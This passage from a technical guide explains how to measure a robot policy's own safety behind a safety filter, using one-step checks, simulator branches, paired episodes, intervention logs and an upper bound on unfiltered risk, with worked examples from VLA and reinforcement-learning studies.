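The evaluator predicts the next state with a simulator or a model, notes whether it lies in the failure set F, and discards it. The robot then executes the filtered action as usual. The sum of vₜ over the episode is the number of pre-filter violations. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, uses a graded version for heating controllers in simulated buildings. If h(s) is the margin between the room temperature and the nearest edge of the comfort band, negative outside the band, then

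V_pre = max(0, −h(f(s, a)))

V_post = max(0, −h(f(s, ã)))

If the model predicts that a room will be 0.4 degrees too cold under the raw action and 0.1 degrees too cold under the executed one, V_pre is 0.4 and V_post is 0.1.

A branch follows the raw policy for longer. At step t, the evaluator saves the simulator's state, switches the filter off and lets the policy control the robot for H steps, with fresh observations at each one. After recording any violations, the evaluator restores the saved state and resumes the filtered episode. In symbols, the branch starts at s′ₜ = sₜ and continues with

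s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ))

B(t, H) = 1 if any of s′ₜ₊₁ to s′ₜ₊H is in F, otherwise 0

With H = 1, this is the one-step check. A longer horizon catches violations that take time to develop and gives the policy a chance to correct itself. The evaluator can add up the constraint cost along the branch instead of recording only whether a violation occurred. Engineers can also build similar branches from real-world logs. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) does this by simulating what would have happened if Waymo's driving system had stayed engaged.

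For a paired episode, the evaluator runs the whole task again from the start without the filter, using the same task, layout and random seed. The difference in cost is

D = C_off − C_on

A pair counts as fixed if only the unfiltered episode contains a violation, and as broken if only the filtered one does.

If the two episodes in a pair share all their randomness, they are identical until the filter first intervenes. (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses the same fact to bound the unfiltered policy's risk.) A branch that starts at the first intervention and runs to the end of the episode is therefore the rest of the unfiltered episode. Branches from later interventions are different because they start from states that only the filtered robot reached.

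### Three episodes in which the counts disagree

| Episode | Interventions | One-step violations | Branch of 10 steps from first intervention | Unfiltered episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing toward a post | 100 | 100 | 1 collision | 1 collision |
| One early correction | 1 | 1 | 10 steps of cost | 40 steps of cost |
| Braking too late | 4 | 0 | 1 collision | 1 collision |

The first episode is the earlier stall at the shelf post. The hand stays 2 cm away while the policy proposes a 5 cm move toward the post at each of the last 100 steps, and each proposal fails the one-step check. Without the filter, the hand would hit the post once and the evaluation would end the episode. Branching at all 100 interventions doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator would count the same collision 100 times.

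In the second case, the policy is about to steer the hand around the left side of a box, through a forbidden zone. The filter redirects one step to the right, and the policy then takes the right-hand route without further correction. If the filter had not intervened, the hand would have spent 40 steps in the zone. The one-step check records only the entry, and a 10-step branch records only 10 of those steps.

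In the third, a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 2 metres per second. It chooses an action ten times a second and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. The policy would start braking 0.6 metres from the wall. The filter starts braking at 1.2 metres and continues for four steps, and then the policy brakes by itself. None of the policy's four raw actions would have made the robot hit the wall in the next step, because each covers at most 20 cm and the wall is still at least 69 cm away. Without the filter, the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second, in the seventh step counting from 1.2 metres.

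The one-step check can catch late braking if the evaluator tests whether the raw action leaves the safe set instead of whether it enters F. But the count then depends on how cautious that set is, so an overcautious filter will make the policy look worse.

The same mismatch appears in research on shields. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) calls an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and notes that the number of necessary interventions can differ from the number of violations the unshielded policy commits.

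The choice of horizon can also change the result drastically. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In one set of runs, the unfiltered controllers kept a safe distance throughout 66.7% of 100-step episodes but only 7.5% of 500-step episodes. A step is 0.1 seconds, and in one of the two traffic scenarios the car ahead starts braking after 10 seconds, exactly when the 100-step episodes end. Increasing the length from 250 to 500 steps did not change the results. A branch needs to be long enough to include the event that tests the policy, and a published result should state the branch's length.

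### Why the filtered robot visits different states

A correction changes where the robot goes next, what its cameras record there, and what the policy then proposes. After a few corrections, the robot may be somewhere its policy would never have taken it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution of states in the training demonstrations p₀ and the distribution the robot visits when a filter corrects its actions p_S. A policy trained on p₀ has to perform on p_S, which can differ considerably.

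In tests on a physical Franka arm with an obstacle across the direct path, using 20 episodes per setting, the VLA policy π0.5 collided in every episode without a filter and in none with it. With the filter, its success rate fell from 30% to 5% at putting a sponge in a basket and from 45% to 5% at closing a drawer. The success rate of a second VLA policy, GR00T N1.5, rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task.

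Huang and colleagues then trained π0.5 on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths and no obstacle. With the same filter, it succeeded in 65% and 75% of episodes. Most of the earlier failures therefore came from unfamiliar states, since the filter still allowed the policy to finish the task.

A one-step check along a filtered episode can thus record mistakes that the filter helped to cause. It also misses mistakes that the policy would have made in states the filter kept it from reaching. Wang's heating study, for example, compares two versions of a small policy, one trained to rely less on its safety layers (a barrier-function filter and a separate runtime guard). With both layers on, training lowered V_pre by 0.0055 on average. With the guard off, the same two policies differed by 0.333, about 60 times as much. V_pre always evaluates the raw action, so the guard can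 affect it only by changing which states the building passes through.

### An exact simulator as the safety filter

Bolla (2026) combined short branches with paired episodes in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, a study of how good a safety filter's predictive model needs to be. Bolla used the simulator itself as a perfect model.

The VLA policies are π0.5, π0-FAST and SmolVLA. Each outputs a chunk of ten actions covering half a second. The robot executes five and then queries the policy again, which Bolla calls a decision. The policies are stochastic, so different random seeds give different chunks in the same situation. The nominal chunk is the one the policy would execute on its own.

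At each decision, the filter saves the simulator state, runs the nominal chunk for ten steps and restores the state. If this violates no constraint, the robot executes that chunk. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 other chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions. One lifts the hand about 2 cm, and the other also moves it away from the nearest object not involved in the task.

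Bolla took four kinds of constraint from SafeVLA-Bench: displacement of objects outside the task, contact force, self-collision and tilt. The limits are the same, except that scoring on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten longer tasks, allows a tilt of 30 degrees instead of 15, though the filter still used 15.

Each filtered episode has an unfiltered partner with the same task, layout and sampling noise. LIBERO-Plus is a version of LIBERO with altered conditions.

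| Policy and benchmark | Pairs | Fixed | Broken | Gain in safe episodes, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 46 | 0 | 11.5 (7.8 to 15.8) |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 200 | 50 | 3 | 23.5 (17.5 to 29.5) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 64 | 1 | 12.6 (9.6 to 15.6) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 122 | 7 | 23.0 (19.0 to 27.2) |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 74 | 0 | 14.8 (11.8 to 17.8) |
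| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 33 | 0 | 15.7 (11.0 to 20.5) |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 55 | 1 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) |
| π0.5, three RoboCasa tasks | 107 | 33 | 0 | 30.8 (23.4 to 39.3) |

On LIBERO-10, the filter raised the share of safe episodes under π0.5 from 70.5% to 94.0%, although it departed from the nominal chunk at only 4.9% of decisions. One bad chunk is enough to make an episode unsafe, so a filter that rarely acts can still change the outcome of many episodes. A low intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe on its own.

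The filter lowered π0.5's task success on LIBERO-10 from 88.0% to 83.0% and changed success by less than three points everywhere else. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%, and the share that were safe but failed rose from 8.5% to 12.5%.

Much of the gain for π0.5 came from the fallback motions rather than the policy's other chunks. Choosing among the chunks without any fallback was 5.8 points less safe than the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points less safe on LIBERO-10. Trying only the fallbacks whenever the nominal chunk looked unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter, respectively. At more than 40% of the decisions with an unsafe nominal chunk, none of 64 chunks sampled from the policy was safe.

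The ten-step lookahead differs slightly from the branch defined above because it plays a fixed chunk to the end, whereas the robot would have stopped after five actions and taken a new observation. Some chunks that fail the check might therefore have been harmless.

### A reference run with the filter in shadow mode

Saving and restoring a simulator thousands of times could disturb the episode even if the filter never acts. Bolla tested this by running the lookahead in shadow mode, where the filter computes its predictions but the robot always executes the nominal chunk. Across 200 pairs of π0.5 episodes, run with and without the shadow filter, the safety result differed in one pair and task success differed in none. Where the logged trajectories diverged, the first difference was in a rendered camera image.

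About one pair in 200 changes its safety result for reasons unrelated to the filter's choices. This is the noise level for the main results, in which 53 pairs in 200 change when the filter acts on LIBERO-10.

On RoboCasa, the shadow-mode runs served as the reference arm. Bolla ran 150 pairs and kept the 107 in which the first decision was the same in both arms. The other 43 pairs already differed before the filter could have changed anything. The RoboCasa gain is the largest in the table but the least general, because 24 of the 33 fixed pairs came from one task, setting up a coffee mug, which π0.5 completed in only 8.5% of unfiltered episodes.

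### What happens when the model sees the wrong state

A physical robot has no exact copy of the world, so Bolla added random errors to the object positions that the lookahead received. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss occurs because an error can put an object past the 5 mm displacement limit. The lookahead then counts that constraint as already broken and cannot flag a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, so that errors acted only through the predicted motion, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

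Real estimators did worse than their typical error would suggest. A neural network that reads positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm on objects outside the task, but the gain with it was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median. The network's largest errors were much bigger than the largest random errors, and it was less accurate on the objects the robot was handling than on other objects. At a quarter of decisions, some constraint registered as already broken in the copy.

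An evaluator who only needs to know whether the raw action was unsafe can use a less accurate model than a filter that must choose a safe replacement. Bolla measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the lookahead still detected unsafe nominal chunks with an AUROC of 0.95, but its rate of picking a safe alternative, when one existed, fell from 100% to 61%, with chance at 28%. However, a high AUROC alone does not guarantee an accurate count of unsafe actions.

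A more serious problem with learned risk models is that they can score well overall but barely distinguish safe from unsafe actions in the same state. Bolla trained six critics, networks that predict whether a chunk of actions will break a constraint, on simulator labels from 46,202 decisions. Five received the chunk as input and reached AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864 across all decisions. The sixth received only the state and also reached 0.864. When the first five ranked 16 chunks at the same state, their AUROCs were only 0.551 to 0.560, where 0.5 is chance.

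These critics' scores mostly reflect how dangerous the situation is. If an evaluator used one of the critics for the one-step check, a high score would not show that the policy's action was at fault, because a careful action in the same situation might score just as high. Only 1,641 of the training decisions had both safe and unsafe chunks to compare, so better training data might improve the ranking.

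### How to analyse paired episodes

Fixed and broken pairs should both appear in a report, because the net change hides how many episodes a filter made worse. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the published rates imply this breakdown of the 200 pairs:

| | Safe with filter | Unsafe with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without filter | 138 | 3 |
| Unsafe without filter | 50 | 9 |

The policy alone was unsafe in 59 episodes. The filter prevented a violation in 50 of these and failed in 9, and another 3 episodes were unsafe only with the filter. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) uses a similar classification for simulated epidemics, where a vaccine divides people into those who catch the disease regardless, those it protects and those who never catch it. A robot filter needs a fourth group because its detours can cause violations, whereas the vaccine in their example can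 only lower the risk of infection.

Pairing also reduces the statistical uncertainty. With M pairs, and Y_on and Y_off equal to 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one, Buffalo and colleagues' formula for the variance of the average difference becomes

variance = (Var(Y_on) + Var(Y_off) − 2 Cov(Y_on, Y_off)) / M

The covariance is positive if the same starting situations tend to be unsafe in both arms. In the LIBERO-10 table, the three terms are 0.056, 0.208 and 2 × 0.027. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for two independent sets of 200 episodes. The reduction in standard error is modest here because the filter fixed most of the unsafe episodes, so few were unsafe in both arms.

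The standard significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the filter had no effect, fixed and broken pairs would be equally likely:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

For 50 and 3, z is 6.5, far larger than chance would produce. When few pairs change, the choice of test version matters. If a small trial has five fixed pairs and none broken, the exact version gives p = 0.063, while the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result, gives 0.031. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version. In 9,595 scenarios without a true effect, its false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the exact version was very conservative, with an average rate of 2%.

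Both versions assume that the pairs are independent, which is often untrue. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, 12 controllers each drove the same 200 starting situations, for 2,400 pairs. The controllers kept a safe distance in 1,001 episodes without the adaptive filter and in 2,262 with it. The filter changed the action at an average of 6.63% of steps. It fixed 1,261 episodes and broke none, likely because earlier braking increases the gap to the car ahead, the only thing the score measures.

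Because one difficult starting situation affects all 12 controllers, Zhou and colleagues treat McNemar's test as supplementary. They rely on a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole starting situations at random, keeps all their episodes together and recomputes the difference. In one of their comparisons, this gave an interval of 18.9–28.9 points, narrower than the 17.8–30.6 from resampling individual episodes. But when Bolla treated the three RoboCasa tasks as clusters, the interval widened from 23.4–39.3 points to 10.5–52.7.

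### When the same seed gives different randomness

Suppose a filter never acts, and the policy is unsafe in 30% of runs by chance. If the two arms share no randomness, 200 pairs will contain about 42 "fixed" episodes and 42 "broken" ones. The net change is still correct on average, but the filter did not prevent a violation in any of the "fixed" episodes.

Using the same seed in both arms does not rule this out. Most random number generators produce a fixed sequence from a given seed, and each draw takes the next number. Buffalo and colleagues describe a simulated epidemic in which a vaccine prevents one person's infection. The program skips the random draw for that person's incubation period, so the next person receives a different number even though their risk has not changed. A robot filter that samples 15 extra chunks can shift the sequence in the same way, and so can a detour that adds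 a few steps of simulated sensor noise. With π0-FAST and SmolVLA, Bolla drew the extra chunks only after the nominal one had failed its check, which left the nominal chunk unchanged.

Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

U = g(seed, event)

For a robot, the label might be "policy noise, decision 12, chunk 1". Extra draws elsewhere then don't change the draw with that label. The evaluator still has to decide which events count as the same. If a filter delays the robot by three seconds and a simulated person bumps the table, the bump could occur at the same time in both arms of the comparison or at the same stage of the task. Either choice is defensible, but each suits a different question.

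Other mismatches come from software and hardware:

- ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* warns that a single seed often determines the randomisation in all parallel environments. It suggests seeding each environment separately or storing its state.
- *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that simulators running on graphics processors (GPUs) give varying results even with fixed seeds. The order of parallel additions affects rounding, and the tiny errors accumulate in tasks with a lot of contact.
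- Batch size can change a neural network's output. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), processing several requests together changed nearly every image from six image generators, despite identical prompts and seeds. A robot policy that samples one chunk in one arm and 16 at once in the other may have the same problem.
- Rendering also matters. The evaluators in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy with its official seeds and got scores that differed by more than 27% on three tasks. They point to small changes in lighting, shadows and object appearance between runs.

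Any difference between a shadow-mode arm and the plain unfiltered run is noise, so the shadow-mode arm measures all of these effects together. If many pairs differ, the evaluator should run several episodes per starting situation in each arm and compare the violation rates. The rates remain valid, even though they don't show which individual episodes the filter fixed.

### Simulators that cannot restore a state

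Branching requires restoring the simulation's state exactly. MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation lists the values to restore: positions, velocities, actuator states, buffers of past signals, time, plugin states, user inputs and the previous step's accelerations, from which the contact solver starts its next calculation. Two copies in which all of these match produce identical results. Leaving out the accelerations has a negligible effect on a single step, but in many systems such differences grow exponentially and the trajectories soon diverge. The evaluator also has to save any state outside the physics engine, such as unexecuted actions in the policy's current chunk and the memory of the controller and filter.

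PhysX, the physics engine behind Isaac Sim, cannot save a simulation's complete state. According to NVIDIA's *Omniverse™ Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations*, the engine carries internal contact information from one step to the next, and users cannot currently store and recover that information. A simulation that resumes from a state with objects in contact may therefore behave differently each time. Bolla could not restore states exactly in ManiSkill3 and SimplerEnv, two benchmarks that use PhysX.

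This failure occurs when the robot is in contact with something, such as a drawer it is pushing or a mug it is holding, which is also when forces and slips matter for counting violations. If the restored copy starts with slightly different contact forces, a 201 N peak in the branch may be due to the restore and not to the policy. The main episode is also affected, because it has to resume from the imperfect save.

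NVIDIA recommends restarting the simulation from the beginning. An evaluator can replay the logged actions up to step t and then let the raw policy take over, but must re-simulate the whole history for every branch. This works only if the replay gives the same result each time, which GPU simulation does not guarantee. A simple test is to save the simulator state, restore it and continue with the same actions, then compare the result with an uninterrupted run. If they differ, separate unfiltered episodes are more reliable than branches.

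### Which quantity answers which question

| Question | Quantity to use | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| At which steps did the policy propose something immediately unsafe? | One-step check | The model, and whether it tests F or the safe set |
| Was this particular intervention necessary? | Branch from that step | Horizon, and which layers stayed on |
| How often would the policy violate constraints without the filter? | Unfiltered episodes | Episode length, and what ends an episode |
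| How many episodes did the filter make safe or unsafe? | Paired episodes | Fixed and broken counts, and the shadow-mode noise level |
| Does the policy cope with states the filter creates? | Branches from later interventions | How many steps of filtering came before |

A claim about the policy's own safety should rest first on unfiltered episodes. These include the policy's recoveries as well as its mistakes, and a long push against a post counts as one collision. Pairing them with filtered episodes adds an estimate of the filter's effect. The one-step check requires the fewest resources of the three and is best for finding the step where something went wrong, but its total should be labeled "unsafe proposals", not "prevented collisions".

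## What does a log of interventions reveal about the policy?

Branches and paired episodes need a simulator or a second run, but a log of interventions takes almost no extra work because the filter already checks every action. Each entry records a disagreement between the policy and the filter, so the totals depend on both, and an overcautious filter can produce a long log for a careful policy. However, the share of episodes with at least one intervention does put an upper limit on the policy's own risk.

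### Five ways to count interventions

Let zₜ be 1 if the filter changed the action at step t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two policies, C and D, each run ten episodes of 200 steps behind the same filter. Policy C triggers the filter throughout the last 100 steps of one episode, while pushing against a post, and never triggers it in the other nine. Policy D triggers it from step 40 to step 49 of every episode.

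| Metric | Definition | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps changed | Average of zₜ | 5% | 5% |
| Distinct events per episode | Steps with zₜ = 1 and zₜ₋₁ = 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Episodes with any intervention | At least one zₜ = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Median correction size | ‖ãₜ − aₜ‖ over steps with zₜ = 1 | 5 cm | 1 cm |
| Time to first intervention | Smallest t with zₜ = 1 | Step 101 once, never in nine episodes | Step 40 in all ten |

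Papers most often report the share of steps, but here it is the only figure that does not distinguish the two policies. The event count needs a rule for gaps, because the definition above counts two events if the filter lets one step through in the middle of a long run of interventions. An evaluator may want to merge events less than, say, half a second apart.

Correction sizes should be measured only over the steps where an intervention changed the policy's action. An average over all steps mixes frequent small corrections with rare large ones, and the largest corrections are often the interesting ones.

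The time to first intervention has a different problem, because many episodes have no intervention. Leaving those episodes out makes the policy look worse than it is. The usual remedy is to divide the number of first interventions in each period by the number of episodes that reached that period without an intervention. Suppose 500 episodes contain 60 first interventions: 6 in steps 1 to 50, 42 in steps 51 to 100, and 12 in steps 101 to 150. If no episode ends before step 150, the rates are 6/500 = 1.2%, 42/494 = 8.5% and 12/452 = 2.7%. The policy's actions conflict with the filter most in the second period, when the robot may be reaching past an obstacle, for example.

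A published intervention rate also needs a stated denominator. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a shield that checks the robot's motion several times during each policy action. If such a shield rejects one check in ten during every action, it has intervened in 10% of checks and 100% of actions. Interventions can also be measured as a share of time. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to hold it. When the filter intervenes, it substitutes a backup command and the shortest holding time. In one test with a simulated cart-pole, the filter's activation rate was 13.91%, the average holding time was 0.201 seconds, and the shortest holding time was 0.04 seconds. If the rate refers to decisions, the backup was in control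 for about 3% of the time.

### What the log has to contain

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Episode, step, time, random seed, task and layout | All counts, and matching episodes between runs |
| Raw action, and the action before and after each layer | Changed steps and correction sizes |
| The filter's verdict: passed, rejected or undecided | Separating approved actions from those that went through by default |
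| Source of the executed action: policy, correction or fallback | Interpreting the correction size |
| Safety margin and the constraints in force | Near misses, and which object caused the rejection |
| Filter version, thresholds and checking rate | Comparisons between runs |
| Saved simulator state at the first intervention | Branching |
| Measured violations, and how the episode ended | The bound on unfiltered risk, and episodes cut short |

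Comparing raw and executed actions doesn't reveal the filter's verdict, because a filter can leave an action unchanged without accepting it. The filter in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the action sampled from a VLA policy with the policy's 12 most likely actions. It keeps the sampled action if it accepts it, if no candidate passes its screening, or if the proposed replacement fails a further check. A log with only a "changed" flag records a zero in all three cases, even though the filter accepted the action only in the first.

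The opposite error is to blame the policy for an intervention that its action did not cause. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can leave a projection filter without a solution, in which case they reused an earlier solution or switched to a failsafe controller. Unless the log marks such steps, a rounding error in the filter looks like a dangerous action proposed by the policy.

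Whenever a filter selects which objects count as obstacles, interpreting its interventions requires knowing which constraints were in force. The attention-guided filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, for example, selects an object at every step to exempt as the policy's target. The same motion toward the same mug can therefore pass the filter at one step and trigger an intervention at the next, and the log can explain the difference only if it records which object was exempt.

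### Interventions without violations, and violations without interventions

A false intervention changes an action that would not have caused a violation. A filter rejects every action it cannot verify, so the number of false interventions depends on the share of safe actions it can verify.

For a robot near people, that share may be small. The shield in Thumm and colleagues' work accounts for every movement its obstacle model permits, as well as measurement errors and delays. Suppose such a shield assumes that a hand can move at 2 metres per second and that the robot arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. It must then reject any motion that would leave the arm within 40 cm of the hand's current position. The log records each rejection as an intervention, even if the person stands still throughout.

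Some filters judge an action only by comparing it with an alternative. The rule that Wagener, Boots and Cheng propose in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* subtracts the estimated risk of handing over to a backup policy from the estimated risk of the proposed action, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.08, the value in one of the paper's experiments, the filter blocks an action with a risk of 0.20 if the backup's risk is 0.01. It passes an action with a risk of 0.97 if the backup's risk is 0.95, because switching would hardly help. The log therefore records an intervention for the first action but not for the second, which is much riskier.

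A missed intervention is a violation that the filter did not block, often because the filter never covered that constraint. Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach the correct button among several while avoiding moving obstacles. They left wrong buttons out of the shield because a button can become invalid the moment the robot touches it, so even a stopped robot could be in violation. The shielded robot never hit an obstacle, but it did press wrong buttons, and the shield did not intervene because it did not check for them.

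A count of zero interventions is limited in the same way. Haroon and colleagues disturbed the thrust of a simulated quadrotor in seven ways, and their filter was never active. But the filter monitored the quadrotor's tilt, while the disturbances acted on its altitude, so the zero count is evidence only that the quadrotor did not tip over, not that its height stayed within safe limits.

A filter can also intervene often and still fail. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a learned filter on several manipulation tasks. On two of them, the filter's vision-language version intervened at rates of 11 to 18%, but the collision rates were still 44 to 72%. Someone who read only the intervention log might have assumed that the filter was preventing collisions.

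### Why rates from different filters are not comparable

The same policy can have very different intervention rates under different conditions. In Haroon and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, the filter's intervention rate was 0.04% under normal conditions. When they made the simulated system 30% lighter without retraining the policy, the rate rose to the 13.91% mentioned above. Larger disturbances also raised it, although every episode ended safely. The filter itself can cause part of such a rise, because its simplified prediction becomes more conservative the further the system is from its balance point.

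The intervention rate can also depend on how a filter corrects an action, even if its test for danger stays the same. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* compares two corrections. One samples several safe actions and picks the closest to the policy's action, and the other hands control to a separate safe policy. The intervention rate was 31.57% with the first and 48.62% with the second on one task, and 68.81% and 82.06% on another. The two tasks with collision rates showed almost no difference, so the effect also depends on the task.

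The earlier example of a robot rolling toward a wall shows how this can happen. Its filter permits at most 2h metres per second at a distance of h metres. The policy proposes 0.5 metres per second at every step, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. One version of the filter lowers a rejected proposal to the fastest permitted speed, while the other replaces it with a retreat at 0.5 metres per second.

| Step | Distance, projection (cm) | Executed speed (m/s) | Correction (m/s) | Distance, replacement (cm) | Executed speed (m/s) | Correction (m/s) |
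|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 20 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the same policy and safety condition, projection intervenes at every step and replacement at every second step, but replacement makes larger corrections. Krasowski and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their experiments. Projection puts the robot at the edge of what the filter permits, which often leaves few verified actions for the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none.

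### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions), using ten random seeds for each. All three filters relied on the same precomputed set of safe states, so the differences between them cannot come from one filter using a more cautious safety condition. The replacement filter drew a random action from the verified ones.

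No filtered agent violated a constraint in training, so violation counts don't distinguish the three filters. The unfiltered agents still violated constraints after their learning had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement intervened much less than projection and had the highest average reward of the three. Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower intervention rate often came with a higher reward. However, each agent learned behind its own filter, so the rates compare pairs of policy and filter and cannot show which policy would be safest alone.

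For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps at which the filter altered the action. Masking leaves no altered action to count, so Krasowski and colleagues use a ratio of volumes instead:

masking rate = average volume of the verified action set over the episode / its volume at the balance point

Suppose the verified range for a one-dimensional action is 1.6 units wide at the balance point and averages 0.8 units wide during an episode. The ratio is 0.5 regardless of which actions the policy preferred, because it reflects the states the robot visited. As the formula is printed, the ratio also falls when the mask becomes tighter, whereas the share of altered steps rises when a filter becomes more active. Krasowski and colleagues plot all three rates on the same axis, but the masking curve has a different meaning, so its height is not comparable with the others.

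To compare two policies by their intervention logs, an evaluator should run both with the same version of the same filter, the same settings and the same starting situations. Even then, the policy that agrees more with the filter will look better, including where the filter is wrong.

### How an intervention rate can fall

In the same benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues tested subtracting a penalty from the reward for each intervention. For both replacement and projection, this gave the lowest intervention rate and the highest reward of the training options they tried. The average reward was also higher than that of the unfiltered agents. A constant penalty was enough on these tasks. They warn, however, that other tasks may need a carefully tuned penalty and that an agent might exploit the penalty in unintended ways.

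Thumm and colleagues found that the useful range of intervention penalties can be narrow. On the button task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the agent triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its task performance collapsed. An evaluator who saw only the intervention log would rate the second agent higher. Intervention rates, like violation rates, should therefore be reported alongside task success.

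The shield protects the robot by making it stop, which is abrupt and takes time to recover from, so Thumm and colleagues add a second layer in front of it. Before the robot starts an action, this layer simulates the complete action followed by a stop. If the robot could hit something, the layer changes the action, which usually makes a later emergency stop unnecessary. One version, proactive replacement, tries random actions until one passes. The other, proactive projection, looks for a reachable position close to the one the policy chose. If either version fails to find an acceptable action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as not moving.

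They tested both versions of the extra layer, replacement and projection, on a simulated six-joint arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. The trained agent triggered a failsafe intervention in 2.5% of its steps with the shield alone, and in about 0.25% with either version of the extra layer. Replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. On the simpler navigation tasks, projection again greatly reduced interventions, but replacement did less well because random sampling often failed to find an acceptable action.

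The drop in failsafe interventions from 2.5% to 0.25% is a tenfold improvement for someone who wants smooth motion, but it doesn't show that the policy is ten times safer. The new layer also overrides the policy, and the 0.25% leaves out its changes. The same raw actions could therefore produce 2.5% without the new layer and 0.25% with it. The agents were also trained separately, so their raw actions may differ, but the failsafe count doesn't show by how much. A log used to judge the policy has to count changes by either layer as interventions.

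### An upper bound on the unfiltered risk

Despite these problems, an intervention log can support a firm statement about the policy alone, because a filtered and an unfiltered run are identical until the filter first intervenes, as explained in the discussion of paired episodes.

Let V mean that an episode contains at least one violation, and I that it contains at least one intervention. In an unfiltered run, I means that the policy proposed at least one action that the filter would have changed. P_off and P_on are the probabilities without and with the filter. Every unfiltered episode with a violation either includes such a proposal or does not:

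P_off(V) = P_off(V and no I) + P_off(V and I)

The filter would have done nothing in the episodes of the first term, so they are equally likely with the filter on:

P_off(V and no I) = P_on(V and no I)

The second term cannot be larger than P_off(I), the probability that the policy ever makes a proposal the filter would change. Up to the first such proposal the two runs are the same, so P_off(I) = P_on(I). Together:

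P_off(V) ≤ P_on(V and no I) + P_on(I) ≤ P_on(V) + P_on(I)

Wagener and colleagues prove the outer inequality, that the unfiltered violation probability is at most the filtered violation probability plus the probability of any intervention. The middle expression is slightly tighter because it counts an episode with both an intervention and a violation only once.

The bound holds even if the filter is poor. If the filter misses a dangerous action, the resulting violation occurs in the filtered run, so the first term includes it. Unnecessary interventions increase the second term, which makes the bound less useful.

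Wagener and colleagues use the bound to train policies that can later run without a filter. Their method penalises the first intervention and treats it as the end of the episode. A policy that does well under these rules rarely triggers the filter, so the bound implies that the policy is almost as safe without the filter as with it.

One of their experiments shows what happens when the second term stays large. A simulated runner called the half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a filter that predicted the height only one step ahead, there were no violations in training, but the trained policy was "consistently unsafe in deployment", when it ran without the filter. A policy trained with a filter that planned 16 steps ahead was consistently safe. If the first policy also had no violations with its filter at the end of training, the bound implies that the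 filter was still intervening in at least as many episodes as were unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step filter probably left some states in which every action triggered an intervention, so the policy could not learn to avoid them.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose a robot completes 500 filtered episodes with no violations, and the filter intervenes at least once in 60 of them. The sample bound is 0/500 + 60/500 = 12%.

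This is a worst case in which all 60 episodes would have ended in a violation. If the evaluator can branch from each of the 60 first interventions and let the policy finish the episode without the filter, the actual number comes out. Say that 15 of the 60 branches contain a violation:

| | Violation without the filter | No violation without the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
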